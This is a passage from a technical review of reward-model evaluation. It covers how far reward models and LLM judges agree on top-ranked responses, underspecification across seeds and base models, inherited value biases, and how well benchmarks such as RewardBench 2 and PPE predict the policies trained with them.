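Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and another LLM checked which criteria each response met. To improve a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse set used responses from several strong models.

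The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubric scores. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The researchers also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B ("strong pairs") and on pairs from the untrained base model ("weak pairs").

| Rubric | Accuracy: strong pairs | Accuracy: weak pairs | Win rate: general | Win rate: health | Win rate: finance |
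|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The accuracies on strong pairs are below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors. In the most informative comparison, one great pair gave higher accuracy on strong responses than one good pair, lower accuracy on weak ones, and a better policy in all three domains, as the theory predicts. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because making the four pairs more diverse slightly lowered accuracy on strong responses, yet the policies improved. With 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.3 points could easily be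 chance.

In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs declined much later. GPT-4.1 both generated the rubrics and judged the responses, which kept the labels consistent but could have biased the results toward responses it prefers. However, the score also rose on HealthBench, which uses rubrics curated by experts, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. Refining a rubric changes much more than its accuracy on the best responses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that accuracy.

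These results are consistent with failures being rare in the candidate pools, because training can exploit errors that are too rare to show up in best-of-32, as in the earlier example of junk responses.

### Measures that give more weight to the top

Several measures can distinguish B from C in the eight-response example. The table compares each model's ranking with A's and includes A's ranking in reverse as a guide to the scales.

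| Measure of agreement with A | B | C | A reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top choice | no | yes | no |
| Top-3 overlap | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Top-4 overlap | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.8, rescaled) | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Weighted tau | 0.47 | 0.83 | −1 |
| NDCG | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

*Same top choice* matches best-of-N when N equals the number of responses in the test. A swap between two nearly equal top responses counts as a complete failure, so the metric needs many prompts to give a useful average.

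*Top-k overlap* is the share of the top k responses that two models have in common. It ignores order within the top k and can depend heavily on k. C has a higher overlap than B at k = 3, but the two tie at k = 4.

*Rank-biased overlap* avoids choosing a single k. It calculates the overlap A_d at each depth d, starting from the top, and gives each depth p times the weight of the one before:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A_d.

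*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses p = 0.8. When the sum stops at eight responses, identical rankings score only 0.83, so the table shows each score divided by that maximum. Without this correction, scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

*Weighted tau* counts pairs, as ordinary tau does, but gives more weight to pairs near the top. *Personalized RewardBench* weights each pair by 1 divided by the sum of its two ranks, so a swap between the best two responses has a weight of 1/3, and a swap between the worst two has a weight of 1/15. The ranks come from the first of the two lists, so the result can depend on which model comes first. B scores 0.47 with A's ranks and 0.70 with its own. A developer with no reason to treat one model as the reference should report both figures.

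*NDCG*, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, comes from search engine evaluation. It divides one model's grade for each response by log₂(position + 1), where position is the response's place in the other model's ranking, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the highest total that any ranking could give. The table assumes that A's grades run from 7 for its best response to 0 for its worst.

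NDCG is a poor choice for raw reward scores because it depends partly on the arbitrary constant C(x) and handles negative scores badly. In the table, even the reversed ranking gets 0.61, and adding 100 to all of A's grades would raise that to 0.98.

A more direct approach is to let B choose and then look up its choice in A's ranking. *Whether or Where?* gives an exact formula for doing this with a single pool of K responses. Number the responses from the lowest score to the highest, and let r_j be the quality of response j. The average quality of the best of N is

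Σ r_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the best of four out of eight, the top-ranked response gets a weight of 50%, the second 29%, the third 14%, the fourth 6% and the fifth 1%. One set of scores gives the result for every N up to K, with no need to simulate draws.

In A's ranking, B's top-scored response is on average 0.36 places below A's own at N = 2, 0.93 places below at N = 4 and one place below at N = 8. For C, the averages are 0.36, 0.21 and 0 places. At N = 8, B's top-scored response is always A's second-best. Whether that matters depends on how much higher A scores its best response than its second-best.

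### How often real scorers share a top choice

Wang and colleagues compared UltraRM-13B with two other reward models, Skywork-Llama and Skywork-Qwen. Pairwise disagreement with UltraRM-13B was only moderately higher for Skywork-Qwen than for Skywork-Llama, but Skywork-Qwen had the same top response as UltraRM-13B on 20% of prompts, compared with 36% for Skywork-Llama.

The researchers made these comparisons to explain an earlier result. They had used one reward model to steer a language model as it generated text, and a different one to score the output. Their method improved on ordinary steering by 0.31 when UltraRM steered and Skywork-Llama scored, but by only 0.06 when Skywork-Qwen steered and UltraRM scored. They suggest the second pair's greater disagreement explains the smaller gain. But the two gains are on different reward scales and come from different steering methods, so they give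 that explanation little support.

Two LLM judges seem to agree much more closely in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026). For each of 200 prompts, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4.8 graded four attempts to improve a piece of writing by criticising and revising it. They chose the same top attempt on 89.5% of prompts, but agreed on only 77.9% of pairs.

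The first figure is higher partly because of how Kim and colleagues treated ties. The judges graded on a scale of 1 to 10, so several attempts could share the highest grade. The researchers counted a match if the two judges had at least one top attempt in common. For the pairwise figure, they dropped every pair to which either judge gave equal grades.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
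|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's grade | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Second judge's grade | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Attempt 2 is in both judges' top sets, so this prompt counts as a match. Of the four pairs that neither judge scored as a tie, the judges agree on three, or 75%. But if each judge had to pick one winner and broke ties at random, both would pick attempt 2 a quarter of the time.

Ties also raise the overlap expected by chance. If each judge has one favourite among four attempts, random grades produce a match 25% of the time. This rises to 83% if each judge has two attempts tied at the top, and a match is certain if one has two and the other has three. The 89.5% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges gave ties. A better figure for best-of-N is the chance that both judges pick the same response when each breaks ties at random. For each prompt, this is the number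 of responses in both top sets divided by the product of the two sets' sizes.

A judge's top choice can also depend on something as minor as the order of the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had LLM judges grade the same responses both with a rubric in a fixed order and with the order balanced to cancel position effects. Across 18 test conditions, the average tau between a judge's two rankings was 0.65 to 0.85, which corresponds to a pairwise agreement of about 82 to 92% if there are no ties. The top response changed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Even gpt-oss-120B, the judge with the least position bias, changed its top choice on 21 to 38% of prompts.

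Two different judges can't be expected to agree on the top response more often than each repeats its own top choice after a harmless change to the prompt. A developer comparing judges should therefore measure each judge's repeat rate first.

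## Do reward models trained on the same data learn the same preferences?

The closest equivalent of a repeat test for a reward model is to train it again on the same data with a different random seed. If the second model ranks responses differently, some of the first model's preferences came from chance. Scoring the same text twice with one model can't show this, because the scores will be identical apart from rounding.

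In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model reads. The researchers then fine-tuned each of the five into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks included judging replies in a dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts.

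The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). But they often chose different responses when picking the best of several samples from a policy. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same response.

| Responses drawn | Summaries: same pretraining seed | Summaries: different pretraining seeds | Dialogue: same pretraining seed | Dialogue: different pretraining seeds | Chance |
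|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% | 3% |

The row for two responses shows ordinary pairwise agreement. If the models were also 71.4% accurate on these summaries and their errors were independent, they would agree on 59% of pairs, so their 78% agreement means they share many of their errors. They still pick different summaries as the best on 60% of prompts when choosing from 16.

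Agreement did not increase with model size. With 16 summaries per prompt, models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 45% of prompts at the smallest size and 40% at the largest. For models that shared a pretraining seed, agreement fell from 70% to 57%.

Reward models that disagree about which response is best can still score each other's choices highly. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher on average than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen summary 1.96 higher, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 higher. So about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with different pretraining did the scoring. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because picking the highest score favours responses that the model happens to overrate. Models with the same pretraining share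 more of this overrating, which makes them poor checks on one another.

### What the preference data leave open

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these differences to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it gives reliable results on held-out data that resembles its training data but variable results on other data.

Suppose, for example, that the preferred response in every training pair is 100 words longer than the other response and contains one more correct fact. Three reward models trained on these pairs learn different rules. The policy then writes response A, with five correct facts in 100 words, and response B, with three correct facts in 500 words.

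| Rule the model learned | Lead of the preferred response in training | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points per fact | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 point per fact, 1 per 100 words | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 points per 100 words | 2 | 2 | 10 |

All three models have the same training loss and correctly rank every test pair of the same kind as the training pairs. They also give the same score gaps on those pairs, so no measure of agreement could distinguish the models there. Adding more such pairs wouldn't help, because none of the pairs separates facts from length. The data also don't determine the constant C(x), but that constant never changes which response to a prompt wins, whereas how much a model rewards facts versus length can.

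When several rules fit the data, the starting weights and the training method determine which one the model learns. This would explain why the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining shapes the features a model has before it trains on preference pairs, and a rule that uses those features is easier to learn. In real data, facts and length are less tightly linked, so the pairs do constrain which rule the model learns, but only weakly when few pairs separate facts from length.

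### Training a policy increases the disagreement

As a policy trains, its responses move away from those the preference data cover. To see how this affected agreement, Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to write summaries. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each test prompt, had the reward models rank them, and calculated Spearman's rho between the rankings from each pair of models.

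The average correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Underspecification predicts this result, though there may be another cause. If a trained policy writes five very similar summaries, two reward models with nearly the same preferences could still rank them differently.

The researchers also combined five reward models into an ensemble. For summaries with the 770-million-parameter models, the table shows the win rate against the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

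| Reward | Best-of-64 win rate | Reference reward after training, β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 79.2% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining seed | 81.4% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 85.0% | 1.85 | 2.04 |

When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered β, the reference reward fell for the single models and for the ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, which is a sign of overoptimisation. It kept rising for the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, but with the smallest reward models even that ensemble led to overoptimisation. The researchers also used a prompted LLM judge as an independent check, and measured more overoptimisation with it than with the reference model.

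In the example with facts and words, two of the three models share an error, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it. The mean score is 6 for A and 8 for B, so the ensemble picks the longer, less informative response.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue replies contained lists, so there was little reason to favour them. Yet lists appeared in about half of the replies from policies trained with the ensemble or with any one of three of its five members. Training with the summary ensemble doubled the length of both the summaries and the passages they copied from the original post.

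In a third task, the reward models scored summaries for factual consistency with their sources. All of them gave higher scores to short summaries with few numbers, which contain less that could be wrong. Ensembles barely helped here, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

Ensembles are often useful for flagging responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between the members change how a response is judged. Far from the training data, all the members may extend the same pattern in the same direction, so that they agree with one another but are all wrong.

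### Varying scores don't always mean different preferences

Training five language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers. Later methods build cheaper ensembles, for example by training small sets of added weights. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the models in these ensembles differ only in their fine-tuning.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used a design that requires even less compute. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, as a reward model, then froze the network and trained ten "reward heads" on top of it. Each head is a single layer that converts the network's 2,048 internal features into a score.

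The heads gave quite different scores to the same response, with a median variance above 3 on each of four parts of the original RewardBench. The heads also differed in how far they scored the preferred response above the rejected one, which a constant offset can't explain.

A difference in scale could explain the variance between heads, though. If three heads score the preferred response 2, 4 and 6 points above the other, the variance of these leads is 4, even though all three rank the two responses in the same order. Variance therefore doesn't measure how often the heads' preferences differ, so a tester has to count the pairs they order differently.

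The shared network also limits what the experiment can show about separately trained reward models, because the heads can differ only in how they weight the same features. With fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima. If training ran to an optimum on the same pairs, all ten heads would give the same score gaps on those pairs. In the experiment, training stopped after half a pass through the data, so some of the variance probably arises because the heads started from different weights and had not finished training.

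Banerjee and colleagues still used the variance in training, by making the KL penalty for each response proportional to it. A policy was therefore penalised more for moving towards responses on which the heads' scores varied more. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty. When scored with a larger reward model, 5% of the first group ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the second. The two groups' average rewards were statistically indistinguishable. But the ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, and the variance was usually well above 1 on the benchmark. If it was also that high during training, some of the benefit may have come simply from a stronger penalty.

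### Scoring every one-word answer

Public reward models differ by more than a random seed, because their developers start from different language models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten of them by having each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they didn't have to choose test responses. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a fragment of code. The models built on Meta's Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

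One developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama preferred "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and slurs, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to code fragments. Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's lowest scores reflect training for harmlessness and the Llama model's reflect training for helpfulness. Since the preference data were the same, at least part of the difference probably came from the underlying language models.

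Every pair of the ten models had a positive Kendall's tau over the tokens the two shared, but the values varied widely. The models' developer, size, base model and rank on RewardBench each predicted this similarity when used alone. In the best combined model, closeness in benchmark rank and a shared base model together explained 80% of the variation, and benchmark rank had by far the larger coefficient. The base model alone explained 27%. If the calculation included each model's perfect correlation with itself, the 80% overstates how well rank predicts the similarity of two different models.

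The researchers then had the models rank about 7,350 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs if there were no ties. The average tau between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs.

Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. Razin, Shang and their colleagues used ArmoRM as the reference reward in the training experiments described earlier.

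### Where the love of freedom comes from

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, much the same team (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether "love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. They used a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two groups of words. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success and ability, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and friendship. The prompts were 54 variations on the original question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best.

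On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, so the models' preferences for these words depended on the prompt.

The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, so there was a lot of overlap. Communion words were also common among the Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

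The language models had the same tendencies before they were trained as reward models. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words than Gemma 2 2B did, while Gemma gave relatively higher probabilities to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

To find the largest differences between the two language models, the researchers used the implicit reward from DPO, β · log(π/π₀), with Gemma as the starting policy π₀ and Llama as the trained policy π. It is the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw logarithm can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability of the token:

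score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. On the original question, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

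Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. One dataset was Skywork, with about 77,000 pairs. The others were samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback.

With Skywork, the gap between the two reward models on agency and communion was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the next few and levelled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. Among the finished models, more data reduced the gap, and the source of the data mattered little. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

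That estimate doesn't carry over to every base model. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones. The gap between Qwen and Llama persisted with 106,000 pairs, and with Skywork it seemed to widen during training. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its original preferences.

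The experiment has other limits. The results during training come from a single prompt, and each point in the comparison of datasets is a single trained model, so some of the variation could come from the random seed. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Updating all the weights might remove more of the inherited preference.

### Are one-word answers too artificial?

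Reward models learn from full responses, so a single token is far outside their training data. Underspecification should make the models disagree arbitrarily on such inputs, and that disagreement may not matter for responses that a policy would write. A tau over a whole vocabulary also gives equal weight to every pair of tokens, including pairs of code fragments that no chatbot would give as an answer when asked for the greatest thing ever. The word dictionaries avoid this second problem but not the first.

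Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper offers some evidence that their findings extend to longer answers. They searched for longer strings with very high or low scores by swapping tokens one at a time, and some single-token patterns reappeared, such as high scores for "love". But the search covered only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so it doesn't test whether Gemma-based and Llama-based models also differ on longer answers. The items from EloEverything are a little more realistic than single tokens, though they average only about two words. Neither paper trained policies with matched Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to see whether the policies favoured different values.

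The experiment with 25 reward models also supports the broader claim that reward models trained on the same data can learn different preferences, and it used ordinary summaries and dialogue replies rather than one-word answers.

Malik and colleagues also used full-length responses when they trained reward models from several base models for *RewardBench 2*. They combined two preference datasets with about 350,000 pairs in total. For each of two base models, the table shows the best reward model they trained on the combined data.

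| Part of the benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Maths | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Staying on topic | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Several correct answers | 87.6 | 76.4 |
| Average | 73.3 | 72.8 |

Although these models have similar averages, their accuracies on safety differ by 9.8 points, so on at least 9.8% of those prompts one model must choose correctly and the other wrongly. Their equal scores on precise instructions don't prove agreement, since they may fail on different prompts. The gaps on maths and on questions with several correct answers are less certain, because those parts have only 183 and 102 prompts. Each model was also the best of several runs with different settings, so the base model may not explain the whole difference.

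The preference data can matter more than the base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.3% for staying on topic when trained only on Skywork, and 76.2% when trained only on the other dataset, Tulu. Tulu did better on factuality, with 75.4% compared with 62.5% for Skywork. Maths scores depended more on the base model. The Qwen-based model in the table scored slightly higher on maths than a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 69.9%.

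## Do benchmark scores predict the policy a reward model will train?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, because training a policy with every candidate takes too much compute. This only works if reward models with higher scores also produce better policies. Since 2024 several teams have tested this by running best-of-N or training policies with many reward models and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. The scores predict best-of-N results fairly well when the reward models differ widely in quality. They predict reinforcement learning results less well, and they are little help in identifying which of several competent reward models will train the best policy.

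### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, and the score is pairwise accuracy.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, only one of the four responses is correct, so random guessing scores 25%. This format explains part of the drop. A model that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, ranks it above all three on 0.9³ ≈ 73% of prompts.

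The sixth domain, Ties, uses prompts with several correct answers. Part of the domain's score depends on whether the model rates every correct answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest-rated correct answer and the highest-rated wrong answer is larger than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated correct answers. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 5 and 3, and its highest-rated wrong answer gets 2. The order is right, but the first gap is 1 and the second is 2, so the model gets only partial credit. Ties is the only domain where the size of the gaps matters.

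The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has 102 prompts and staying on topic has 495, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one prompt on staying on topic. The top model in the published table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions, and no other model did better on either.

### Best-of-N results follow the benchmark

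To test RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following. The models' average results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the most predictive domain, while Ties and staying on topic were less predictive.

The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate all the responses. When they tried three stronger policies, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less. Results on the different tests also stopped correlating with one another. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87.

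### Reinforcement learning results often don't

Malik and colleagues also trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They averaged the results over nine tests, and the untrained policy's average was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
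| Same lineage and prompts, but poor scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet they barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained model, so a difference in "lineage" here means only a difference in later training.

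The correlation between benchmark and outcome therefore depends on which reward models one includes. These figures are calculated from the published results.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three poor ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine in the first row | 0.71 | −0.26 |

A developer can rely on the benchmark to avoid a terrible reward model, but using it to choose among the 14 competent models would have meant picking the one whose policy did worst. The original RewardBench does no better on these 14, with a correlation of −0.81. Best-of-16 results also fail to predict PPO results. The two have a correlation of −0.54 among the same 14 models, so no benchmark could predict both well.

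One comparison isolates the effect of lineage. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two from Tulu 3 8B SFT, using the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based model scored slightly higher in best-of-16 (54.7, against 53.6 and 53.0) but lower in PPO (56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3). The gap remained when they repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty.

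They don't establish why lineage matters. In a separate experiment, they found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This preference can't be the whole explanation, because every response in PPO comes from the policy, and a bonus given equally to all of them would cancel out like the constant C(x).

The narrow range in the first row could also be mostly chance. It spans only 1.2 points across nine models, and the two Tulu-based reward models with identical listed settings differ by 0.8 points after PPO. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from runs with several settings. A careful developer would do the same, but this hides cases where a policy improved at first and then got worse.

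### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Standard tests may miss what users care about. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies instead and used the votes to validate their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

One part of PPE contains 16,038 pairs of chatbot responses with votes from 6,120 people, and the other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers. Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics in 12 domains, with seven metrics in seven categories of the human votes and five metrics on five checkable tests.

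They then selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each model scored 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine models. The researchers used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users compared them blind over six days.

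| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (starting policy)* | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

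Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the bottom four policies can't be distinguished from the starting policy. The 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between each reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the human ranking barely predicted them. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked chatbots well but did poorly on individual pairs, and it trained a policy no better than the starting one. Frick and colleagues suggest that rankings of chatbots are too coarse. The training method supports this explanation, because all 16 responses to a prompt come from one policy, so knowing which chatbot is better doesn't help to choose between them.

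Three other metrics had some predictive value, but less than accuracy. One compares each chatbot's win rates against the others, and the other two measure how confidently the reward model separates chatbots. On the checkable tests, maths was the most predictive subject. The most consistent metric was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reward model's scores separate correct from incorrect answers. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. That may partly reflect how the models were selected, since all nine had done well on RewardBench and their scores there varied little.

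A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the outcome better than its average score did. When Frick and colleagues standardised the scores in each category of human votes and took low quantiles of them, accuracy's correlation with the outcome reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

All of these results come from nine trained policies. The headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance. The researchers examined 49 combinations of metric and category on the human votes and 25 on the checkable tests. If none had any predictive value, about four of the 74 would still pass the 0.67 threshold in one direction or the other.

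The correlation between accuracy on checkable answers and Arena score also depends heavily on one reward model. It is 0.60 across the nine models in the table, but falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which several of the same researchers had helped to build. The experiment also used only DPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that methods such as PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

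### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Neither experiment measures policy regret, because that requires a reference reward and a policy trained on it. Wen and colleagues therefore built a synthetic version of the problem. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model then served as the reference, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. The design needs only ten policies for each optimisation method, because every reference can score all of them.

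The exact policy regret is too hard to calculate, since it requires the best possible policy at a given KL divergence. As a substitute, Wen and colleagues use the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π_proxy) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_ref) − J(π₀)).

Here J is the average reference reward of a policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and π_proxy and π_ref are the policies trained on the proxy and the reference with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 2, the policy trained on the reference averages 5, and the policy trained on the proxy averages 4.1, then the NDR is (4.1 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.7. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A value of 1 means training on the proxy improved the policy as much as training on the reference did, 0 means it brought no improvement, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

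The two runs share their settings but may move different distances from the starting policy, so the ratio also reflects how fast each reward model changes the policy. It can exceed 1 if training on the proxy improves the policy faster than training on the reference, as happened for a while with one proxy in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench's own responses, using the reference model's preferences as labels. They compared this accuracy with the NDR for best-of-1,280 and for PPO without a KL penalty.

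| How well accuracy predicts the NDR | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows the result of picking the most accurate of the nine proxies. The reciprocal rank is 1 if that proxy's policy comes first out of nine, ½ if it comes second, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would average 0.31. So accuracy clearly helps, but the most accurate proxy often doesn't produce the best policy.

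These correlations are less precise than they would be with 90 independent data points, because each reward model appears in 18 of the 90 combinations. The same paper reports a second set of PPO results with the same reward models. Without a KL penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 in the second set, compared with 0.61 in the first. The correlation in the second set was 0.67 with a KL penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. Wen and colleagues think a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable, but the two results without a penalty differ by 0.13, so the comparison is uncertain.

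### Why similar accuracy can give different outcomes

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case, where the proxy score is the reference reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Let d be the variance of the reference reward divided by the variance of the proxy score. If optimisation raises the average proxy score by 1, the reference reward then rises by d. They solved the relationship between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

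accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π.

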